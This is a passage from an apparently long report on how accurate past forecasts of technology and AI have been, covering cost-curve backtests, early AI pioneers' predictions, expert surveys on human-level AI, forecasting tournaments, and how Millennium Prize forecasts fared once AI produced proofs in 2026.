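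A second difference is whether anyone can measure progress. Solar companies compete on dollars per watt, and buyers can measure a panel's output. The important quantity for a self-driving car is how often it makes a terrible mistake. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them about 300 million miles without a death. In 2016 no company had driven anywhere near that many. Companies had impressive demonstrations, which showed that a car could handle ordinary traffic but gave little evidence about rare events.

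Regulation also matters, especially when it changes during a project. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators required changes to reactors that were already half built, and the owners paid interest on their loans during the delays. The changes may well have been justified, but forecasters could not have predicted them from a curve fitted to earlier reactors. The Chinese solar market in 2026 shows that rules can also interrupt a good trend, at least in the amount of solar power people install.

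The most important difference may be whether the technology already works. Solar cells already turned light into electricity in the 1950s, and the remaining task was to make them cheaper. In the mid-2010s nobody could build a car that drove itself safely across a city, or grow a thick steak, which needs something like blood vessels to feed the cells in the middle. A cost curve starts with the first product on sale, so it can't be used to predict when that product will arrive. The Office of Technology Assessment had made a similar point about the deadlines of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme.

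None of these differences is a firm rule. Concentrated solar plants are large and built on site, yet their costs fell by about 7% a year in Farmer and Lafond's data. The cost of reading a human genome fell by more than half each year, partly because scientists invented entirely new methods. With so few cases, it is also easy to find an explanation once the results are known.

### Technologies missing from the data

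The backtests also have a selection problem. Nagy and colleagues included every technology they could find with at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and production. This requirement excluded products that failed before they had been produced for ten years, and cultured meat and self-driving cars could not have met it either.

Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their 66 technologies for not improving reliably, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen by about 13% a year. This made sense because they wanted to study improving technologies, but they judged improvement from each technology's whole history. A forecaster in 1970 would not have had that history and would have had to decide whether to include nuclear power before its costs rose.

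A cost database that covers only successful technologies can make forecasts for new ones too optimistic. Suppose 100 new technologies appear, of which 20 get steadily cheaper by 10% a year and 80 stall or vanish. A database of the 20 would correctly show that their costs are quite predictable. Someone who used it to forecast the next new technology would expect its cost to fall 10% a year, when the chance of any lasting fall is only 20%. The real proportions are unknown, but Way and colleagues write that inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies.

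Farmer and Lafond checked whether their results depended on the choice of data by repeatedly removing a random half of the 53 technologies. The pattern of errors hardly changed, which shows that no single technology was responsible for the result. The test can't show the effect of leaving failed technologies out of the data, because every random half still consists of successes.

The successes are not very varied either. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and much of the data on chemicals comes from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. Those records end the year before the 1973 oil crisis, which sharply raised the price of the oil and gas that many chemicals are made from.

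## Checking old forecasts of technology and of AI against what happened

Farmer and Lafond could check a cost forecast by looking up a later price, but most technology forecasts are statements in books, speeches and reports, so somebody has to judge whether each one came true. Few researchers have done this for forecasts made more than 20 years ahead. Their verdicts range from fairly good to very poor, partly because they disagree about what counts as a success.

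### Kahn and Wiener's list for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected works of professional futurism. It listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list.

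*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) explains that each expert gave every forecast one of five grades: 1 ("Bingo") if a remarkable prediction had come true, 2 ("Okay") if a good one had, 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average grade of 2 or lower and so counted as accurate. The best included cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers throughout business, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

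Averaging the grades makes this a harsh test. If six experts grade it "Okay" and two grade it "Oops", the average is 2.5 and the forecast fails, although three-quarters of the panel thinks it came true. The experts also differed greatly in how many forecasts they accepted, so the 45% figure is only rough.

About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. This gap is harder to explain by how the forecasts were graded. Albright thinks it exists because computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

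The successful forecast that computers would be used throughout business gives limited reason for confidence in AI forecasts, because companies already had computers and the change required more of them. RAND's panels also forecast computing in the 1960s, and they expected machines that could translate or diagnose decades before they arrived.

Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list, which might mean several things. Muehlhauser found a clue in a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they considered even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have put the first 100 above 83%. If they had given each of those a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45,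 much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. (They did say that the book was not an attempt to predict the future, but it is hard to read the list any other way.)

### Experts on whether, models on when

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

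*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) summarises how old technology forecasts were scored and how they did. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the time horizon on either side of the predicted year, so one made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event came between 2007 and 2013. Nearly 40% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though the rule gave them more years of leeway.

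Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, gave the most accurate dates, while experts produced the most forecasts that came true at some point. This fits the results of the RAND panels, although a forecast is much more likely to count as correct when its date is ignored, as with Japan's surveys.

### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a more favorable conclusion about long-range forecasts. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts they felt qualified to judge from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), with partial credit in between. Kott and Perconti described the overall accuracy as "quite high".

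A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, some technologically advanced country had a fully tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in experimental use. This tested capability rather than use, as those terms were used earlier. A device forecast for 2020 that arrived in 2001 also got full marks, though it would have failed under the 30% rule. This difference in how timing was scored could alone explain much of the gap between a "quite high" score and 14%.

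Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to assess, which probably removed some that would have counted as correct only because they were vague. They also deleted caveats, which made the forecasts harder to meet. A claim that a technology might be available if research went well became a claim that it would be available.

Even specialists disagreed about fairly concrete forecasts. Eight scientists scored the forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned. Six gave it 1, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it 0. The final scores usually followed the prevailing opinion and gave more weight to the most knowledgeable scientists, rather than averaging the individual scores.

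### What Simon and Minsky predicted

The best-known failed forecasts in AI come from a few of its founders. Muehlhauser (2016), who worked for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, reviewed past AI forecasts and traced many of them to their original sources. The table lists the main forecasts by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky of MIT, and the British mathematician I. J. Good.

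| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | Within ten years a computer will be world chess champion | A computer beat the champion in 1997, 30 years late |
| Simon, 1957 | Within ten years a computer will write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | Hard to judge. In 1997 an audience in Oregon mistook a program's piece for real Bach |
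| Simon, 1960 | Machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | Not by 1980 |
| Minsky, 1961 | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | Not by his death in 2016 |
| Good, 1962 | Machines take over the hardest problems in science around 1978 | Not by 1978 |
| Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation, "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" | Not by the late 1990s |
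| Good, 1970 | A machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, plus or minus ten years | Not by 2004 |

Simon expected people to keep many jobs, although his 1960 forecast sounds like one of mass unemployment. He distinguished what machines would be technologically able to do from what they could do profitably. He thought people would keep an advantage in work on rough ground, in some kinds of problem solving and in services where customers want to meet a person. He was therefore forecasting something less than HLMI, which has to be cheaper than people at everything, but he was still badly wrong about the technology.

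The most extreme quotation may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and 400 years. But Muehlhauser could not find Minsky saying this before 1981, so what Minsky believed in 1970 remains unclear.

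Others at the time were more careful. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components performed a function together and no single component had a simple job. This is a fair description of the neural networks that later performed both tasks. Yet in 1963 he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two. At the 1961 event where Shannon spoke, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait for the achievements Minsky was promising, and whether he would live to see them. He died in 2002, before most of them had happened.

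The harshest critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the field's methods in a 1965 paper for RAND. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) compares him with the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name. Dreyfus turned out to be much closer to the truth, even though the organisers were experts on computers and he was an outsider, which made them the people to trust by any reasonable standard of the time. Expertise in building the technology was a poor guide to who could forecast it, and there were no track records to consult instead.

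### Michie's survey and the question of hype

A 1972 survey gives a broader view of the field than the forecasts of a few famous people. The Edinburgh researcher Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. He published the results in 1973. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years.

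AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports 63 respondents and a median prediction of 50 years, or 2022. The respondents could not choose a date between 20 and 50 years away, so the true median may have been earlier. Even so, these researchers do not look more optimistic than those surveyed from 2005 onwards, whose median predictions were typically 20 to 40 years away.

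Michie's respondents were much less optimistic than people who published dates voluntarily. In a collection of public AI predictions examined by AI Impacts, the median was 30 years ahead, and all six predictions from before 1980 were below it. If early forecasters had been like later ones, each prediction would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been under 2%. As with cultured meat, doubters rarely publish a date, so public statements probably exaggerate what the field believed. The timing of Michie's survey may also matter, because by 1972 researchers had had several years of disappointments.

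Muehlhauser concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that AI was not over-hyped throughout its history. He thought later writers had often exaggerated even the early hype. After 1973, few experts talked about human-level AI as a prospect for the next few decades. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems for particular jobs. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel to warn that expectations were too high.

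He also tried to imagine what he would have believed in the 1960s. If he had studied the question for under 15 hours and talked mostly to optimistic experts, he might well have accepted the dates they predicted. After more than 40 hours of study, he thought he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admitted that this was weak evidence because he already knew who had been right.

### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

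Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) is the most influential study of AI forecasts as a group. It used a collection of 257 predictions going back to 1950, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

To compare the predictions, the researchers converted each one to a single year. They used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year if a forecaster gave it a 50% chance. If a prediction was about something slightly less or much more capable than a person, they used its date unchanged. One researcher made all the conversions alone and had to decide what phrases like "within thirty years" meant.

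Reducing each prediction to a single year is sensible for most predictions but hides how unsure some forecasters were. Good's forecast of 1994, plus or minus ten years, becomes just 1994. In 1977 McCarthy said AI would take between five and 500 years, and taking the midpoint would turn this into a forecast for 2229.

Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular theories, one of which is that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying of old age. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the theory.

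The other theory is that forecasters always predict human-level AI in about 20 years, because that is soon enough to excite people but too far off for anyone to hold the forecaster to it. The data gave this some support. Experts predicted it would arrive in 16 to 25 years in 21 of their 62 predictions (34%), and journalists, writers and other non-experts did so in 13 of 33 (39%). The two groups' predictions had almost the same distribution overall. Experts also often disagreed with each other by 50 years or more.

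They found the similarity damning because it suggested that experts were guessing in the same way as everyone else. They had expected this, since experts tend to judge well when they get quick feedback on many similar cases, and AI forecasters get almost none. But two groups can choose similar dates for different reasons, and with only 33 non-experts, a moderate difference between the groups would be hard to detect.

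The collection was also rather narrow. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions in a later version came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The institute that assembled the collection had close ties to the second group.

### Do failed forecasts resemble the new ones?

By 2012, the dates of 15 of the 95 predictions had passed. Armstrong and Sotala noticed that these predictions had time horizons much like those of the others, and inferred that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes.

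AI Impacts found a flaw in this reasoning. Suppose that in each of 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person forecasts AI in ten years, another in 20 and another in 30. By 2005, three of the ten-year forecasts have failed, but only two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. Shorter forecasts make up more of the failures even though forecasters' habits never changed, because long forecasts take longer to fail. If the failed forecasts in a real collection have a similar mix of lengths to the whole collection, the habits probably did change.

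This removes one argument against modern forecasts, but predictions made before and after 2000 look very similar. If people keep giving the same number of years while decades pass, they may not be learning much from what happens in the field.

Forecasters can still have good reason to keep predicting that AI is the same number of years away. If AI depends on a discovery that has a 3% chance of happening each year, whatever has happened before, the chance that nobody has made it after n years is 0.97 to the power n, which falls to one half after about 23 years. A forecaster could therefore say "about 23 years" in 1970, 1990 and 2010, and her reasoning would be sound each time even if the discovery came later than she predicted. Few people would defend a constant 3% chance as a model of AI, though, since the field had far more researchers and computing power in 2010 than in 1970.

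### Scoring Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, commissioned another test. He had argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history, and critics replied that nobody can foresee things so far ahead. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he chose three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because they were famous for their stories and not for accurate forecasts.

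The research company Arb searched about a third of the writers' non-fiction and collected hundreds of predictions. Its scorers marked each one as right, as wrong, or as ambiguous or a near miss. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assumed the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The table covers predictions with a time horizon of at least 30 years.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right of all |
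|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to read documents and passages from books, but he also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. On the predictions that scorers considered most difficult, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong.

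Karnofsky called the overall record "fine". He argued that if writers who were more or less guessing could get nearly half their predictions right, people should take careful modern work on AI seriously.

The software engineer Dan Luu objected that this assessment was too generous. He argued that near misses, which the percentages leave out, should count as misses, and including them gives the lower figures in the last column. He also argued that some of the successes were barely predictions. Scorers marked one "unambiguously right" although it was a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting, and another said only that something "may well" happen. Luu accused Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding up in favour of his own conclusion.

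Luu also graded well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia, and the best of those whose predictions he could score got 10%. He refused to grade statements that something "may" happen, because nothing could prove them wrong. The rule is fair, but it leaves only a forecaster's more confident statements, which are the most likely to fail.

### Why scores differ so much

Judges have disagreed widely about the accuracy of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions. His business partner Peter Diamandis credited him with 86% accuracy, citing a list of predictions on Wikipedia. Luu went through the same list and found 4 correct out of the 59 he could rate, or 7%. Volunteers who checked Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 found about as many true or partly true as false or partly false. Armstrong and colleagues called that result "surprisingly good", but they found Kurzweil's self-assessment very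 inaccurate.

Vague wording causes much of the disagreement, since a lenient judge can usually find a reading under which a vague statement came true. People can't even agree on how many forecasts a text contains. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used language models to repeat part of Arb's work on a single Asimov article. One model found between 6 and 17 predictions in the article, depending on the run. A more consistent model found ten predictions that matched Arb's and gave seven of them the same score. Where scores differed, the models were generally harsher.

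People also remember forecasts selectively. A futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 20 right has a success rate of 4%, but can still publish an impressive list of 20. Critics of AI select the failures instead, by collecting embarrassing quotations. Armstrong and Sotala cited the *Life* article as an example of someone claiming that AI was just around the corner, four decades after Minsky had disowned the quotation it attributed to him. Hardly anyone quotes the 42% of Michie's respondents who expected to wait more than 50 years.

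The lack of probabilities may be the hardest problem to fix afterwards. Asimov might have thought his phone screen had a 20% chance or a 95% chance, and scorers can't now find out which. This matters because getting half of one's predictions right is impressive only if they were surprising. Arb tried to allow for this by rating each prediction's difficulty, but its scorers already knew the outcomes, and knowing an outcome tends to make it seem obvious.

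### The argument from past failure after 2026

Sceptics have argued that people should discount any forecast of advanced AI because researchers have been promising it since the 1950s. The results of 2026 have weakened that argument, but they do not show that recent forecasters are reliable.

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished between "grind", the hard work that managers can schedule fairly well, and "insight", the new ideas that nobody can schedule. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and they thought its age suggested that a proof was probably not close. AI proved it in November 2026. Anyone who had concluded from the failures of the 1960s that machines would not produce this kind of insight for a very long time was wrong.

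Failed forecasts of human-level AI were always weak evidence about when it would arrive. Someone who had said every year since 1957 that it was 20 years away would have made about 50 failed forecasts by the end of 2026, whether it went on to arrive in 2030 or in 2130.

Past failures are still a good reason to distrust precise dates. Armstrong and Sotala drew this lesson and wanted forecasts to include much wider uncertainty, which is different from predicting a later date. In the broader set of technologies that Fye and colleagues studied, forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early.

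A machine that proved the Riemann hypothesis would not necessarily be HLMI, because mathematics is only one of the many tasks that HLMI would have to cover. Many early researchers thought that a machine that mastered chess would have reached the core of human intelligence, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 could only play chess. This comparison supports sceptics less than it used to, because models that do advanced mathematics can also translate and write software.

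Many of the predictions in the 2012 collection cannot be scored yet. Those made in 2012 for 16 to 25 years ahead, a popular range, are for dates between 2028 and 2037.

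## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI, 2016 to 2026

Most older predictions of human-level AI came from people who chose to publish them. Since 2016, researchers have instead put fixed questions to large groups and asked for probabilities. Some survey people who work on AI, and others run tournaments for skilled forecasters. Enough of these questions now have answers to show where each group went wrong.

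### How a survey produces a date

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 survey, they reached by email about 18,500 people who had published in one of six leading conferences and journals the year before. They offered each person $50 and kept the invitation vague so that it would not mainly attract people with strong views on the future of AI. Only 15% replied. The team checked whether the low response rate had distorted the results and found no large effect, but such a check can't show what non-respondents think.

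Half the respondents, chosen at random, estimated how many years it would take for an event to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that it would be feasible by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The two versions should have produced the same forecast, but high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reached a 50% chance after 17 years in the first and 34 years in the second. Grace and colleagues did not know which was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

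The team calculated that date from an average of all the responses, so it is not the middle respondent's answer. They fitted a smooth curve through each person's three answers to get a probability for every year. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

A minority of respondents can move this average a long way. If 40% think HLMI is practically impossible this century, the average can reach 50% only when the other 60% put the chance at about 83%. The average is just as sensitive for early dates. In the 2023 survey, the average chance of HLMI by 2027 was 10%, which could mean that nearly everyone put the chance near 10%, or that one researcher in five put it at 50% and the rest ruled it out.

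### The jump from 2060 to 2047

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between the 2016 survey, which gave 2061, and the 2022 survey, which gave 2060. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* included some of the 2016 respondents, whose date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to show that this was a real change.

The forecast date then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were about 14 months apart. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that period. The 2023 survey also covered more conferences, but respondents from the original two gave much the same answers as the others.

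The forecasts for the 32 tasks included in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven of them moved later. Respondents seem to have revised their general impression of AI much more than their views about when it could do particular tasks.

The forecast date for the full automation of labour, which covers every occupation instead of every task, also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116. It was still 69 years later than the date for every task, although the two events are nearly identical.

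Different people answered the two questions, so the discrepancy does not mean that any respondent was inconsistent. The people asked about occupations had also just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. The most common suggestions were jobs in computing and mathematics, so many respondents apparently expected their own field to be among the last. Thinking about specific jobs may bring to mind obstacles that thinking about "every task" does not.

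Whatever the cause, researchers evidently don't have a settled date in mind when they answer a survey. Many of them work on something like image recognition and may never have considered the question. The gap between the two wordings is five times as large as the 13-year shift that attracted so much attention. The direction of that shift is better evidence than either date, because it comes from asking the same question twice.

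In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated this as the most recent large survey of AI researchers. It is now cited as a 2025 work because a journal published it in October 2025, but the answers date from October 2023.

### Grading the surveys' milestones

Nobody can score the HLMI dates yet, but many of the forecasts for narrower tasks can now be checked. The blogger Alexander graded the 2016 list in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and was at first impressed. The panel's dates were too early for six tasks and too late for six. It correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by 2023.

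The 2022 panel did much worse. AI had completed nine of the tasks by the time Alexander graded them, and the panel had expected all nine to come later. Several had been completed before the survey went out. For example, an AI beat top poker professionals in 2019, but the 2022 panel expected this to happen in 2027. ChatGPT completed five more of the tasks within about three months of the survey, though the panel had expected them to take four to ten years.

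The count of nine early and none late is weaker evidence against the panel's forecasts than it appears. All the predicted dates were 2024 or later, so any task completed by 2023 had to count as early. But eight of the nine were completed before the year by which the panel gave them even a 10% chance. If the panel were well calibrated, that would happen for only about three of the 32 tasks, no matter how long the follow-up.

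Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a "hard but not impossible" problem, and give the same number whenever someone asks. The respondents' typical date moved three years later between 2016 and 2022. It would have moved six years if they had been doing only that, and not at all if they had been predicting a fixed event.

The 2022 panel also did poorly at predicting the order in which AI would master the tasks. The correlation between the predicted and actual orders was only about 0.1 to 0.2. The panel expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds first, but AI had still not done so when Alexander wrote. AI also could not yet fold laundry as well as the best humans, which the 2016 panel had expected by about 2021.

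The largest errors were in mathematics. In 2016 the panel estimated that AI would prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals by 2066. In 2023 researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for each of the seven in 2000. AI solved one of them less than three years after the survey.

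### Forecasting sites and tournaments

Unlike surveys, forecasting tournaments score participants on their accuracy, which gives them a reason to think harder and lets organisers identify the best forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made the method well known after his team took part in a forecasting contest that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011 to 2015. He called the most accurate 2% of participants each year "superforecasters", and they tended to stay accurate in later years.

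Metaculus is a website that runs as a permanent forecasting tournament. Anyone can give a probability on a question, change it as news arrives and earn a score when the question is settled. The site combines the individual forecasts into one, and one version of the combined forecast gives more weight to people with better records.

Alexander reports an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The analysis compared the site's forecasts with a simple formula that predicts events from how often similar ones have happened before. The forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points on questions in general and by 0.88 points on AI questions. AI may be harder to forecast, or the site may ask harder questions about it.

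Its best-known AI questions concern AGI. One version requires a system that can pass a university entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The stricter version includes answering expert-level questions and using a robot to assemble a model from instructions. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts for both versions have shortened from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025.

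### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid for a forecasting tournament on four benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems. Professional forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach by the end of June in each of the next four years. The table shows their central forecasts for 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
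|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. The mathematics result was close to what they had expected for 2025. Steinhardt had thought even the progress they predicted was surprisingly fast, and he suspected that most AI researchers would have made worse forecasts.

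The large error in the mathematics forecast was partly due to luck. Google announced Minerva, the system that achieved the top score, in the last days before the deadline. A week earlier, the best score had been much closer to the forecast. Progress came in one large step, which people tend to miss when they forecast by extending a smooth curve.

The last row went the other way. Researchers had made systems more capable much faster than they had made them hard to fool.

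### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a larger tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various global risks, including AI. Participants made forecasts alone, then joined teams and tried to change each other's minds. Most of the interest was in the chance of human extinction by 2100, but the organisers also included questions that would be settled within three years.

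One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance by 2025, with a central estimate of 2035. The experts gave it 8.6%, with a central estimate of 2030. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores. The superforecasters' Brier score was therefore 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

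Both groups also thought the outcomes of the other AI questions unlikely. The superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance, and the experts 21.4%, to a score on the MATH benchmark as high as the one AI reached by mid-2025. The corresponding figures were 7.2% and 25% for MMLU, and 20.1% and 43.5% for a test of reading long passages.

The experts were consistently less wrong about AI than the superforecasters, but no more accurate across the tournament as a whole. Participants overestimated progress in some other technologies, including how far the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would fall and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

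### Forecasting one year ahead

Forecasts of AI over a single year have been more accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews predictions people submitted for 2025. The forecasters' combined prediction was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

Forecasters have most often underestimated what AI can do on tests, especially in mathematics. They have overestimated robots' dexterity, how hard AI systems would be to fool and, at least in 2025, how much attention the public would give AI. A rule such as "everything comes sooner than experts think" would therefore have given wrong predictions for tasks such as laundry.

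### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The surveys by Grace and colleagues are years apart, and few people have answered more than one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to fix both problems. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 339 experts to answer questions about once a month for three years. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

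Participants spend about 45 minutes on a typical survey and explain their reasoning. The organisers pay prizes for accuracy under rules that reward people for stating what they believe. For questions without good data, they plan to ask the panel for its best estimate of the true value when the forecast date arrives.

The first surveys, in 2025, found that experts expected large changes by 2030, but far smaller ones than the heads of AI companies were predicting. The median expert thought that by then AI would assist with 18% of American working hours, up from about 4% in late 2024, and use 7% of the country's electricity, up from about 1%. Experts generally expected faster progress than the public did. Computer scientists, economists and policy researchers gave similar answers. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement among experts, and the rest from each expert's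 uncertainty.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported as a headline result that experts gave a 23% chance to the fastest of three scenarios for 2030, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people in most fields. This was misleading, because the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose the fastest scenario should have answered 23%, even if she was also certain that they would be wrong. Readers criticised the article on this point, and the panel's organisers corrected both the article and the report.

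### Scoring the Millennium Prize forecast

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts' estimates, made in August and September 2025, of the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median estimate was 60%. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less, and a quarter gave 81% or more.

The answer came within about a year. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of computer code (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking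 programs and confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

The forecast concerned any Millennium problem, so Navier–Stokes was enough and the Riemann hypothesis does not affect anyone's score. According to Murphy and colleagues, the question requires a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute that someone has found a solution. Five specialists must then decide whether the AI's contribution was original and important, and whether the solution would probably have been impossible without it. The specialists' criteria should be easy to meet when an AI wrote the proof.

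The table shows the Brier scores if the event counts for all three dates. A forecast of 30%, for example, scores 0.7², or 0.49.

| Deadline (end of year) | Lower quartile | Middle expert | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% → 0.94 | 10% → 0.81 | 20% → 0.64 |
| 2030 | 10% → 0.81 | 20% → 0.64 | 50% → 0.25 |
| 2040 | 30% → 0.49 | 60% → 0.16 | 81% → 0.04 |

The 2040 row makes the panel look more accurate than it was. An expert who gave 81% scores an excellent 0.04, but may well have expected a date around 2035. The earlier deadlines test timing better, and even the upper quartile scored badly for 2027.

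The first row could still change. A solver must wait at least two years after publication for the prize, and several sceptics on the panel cited this wait as a reason for their low forecasts for 2027 and 2030. The question requires only a report of a solution, so the institute could satisfy it before awarding the prize. If the institute reports nothing until late 2028, the 2027 question will be settled as "no", and the expert who gave 3% will have an almost perfect score because of the delay rather than any limit on what AI can do.

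Many of the low forecasters had also argued from the historical rate. One of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years, or 0.04 a year. If that rate continued, the chance of at least one solution within t years would be

1 − e^(−0.04t)

Counting from September 2025, this gives a probability of about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The panel's median forecasts for AI were 10% and 20% for the first two dates, almost exactly what would be expected from human mathematicians working as slowly as before.

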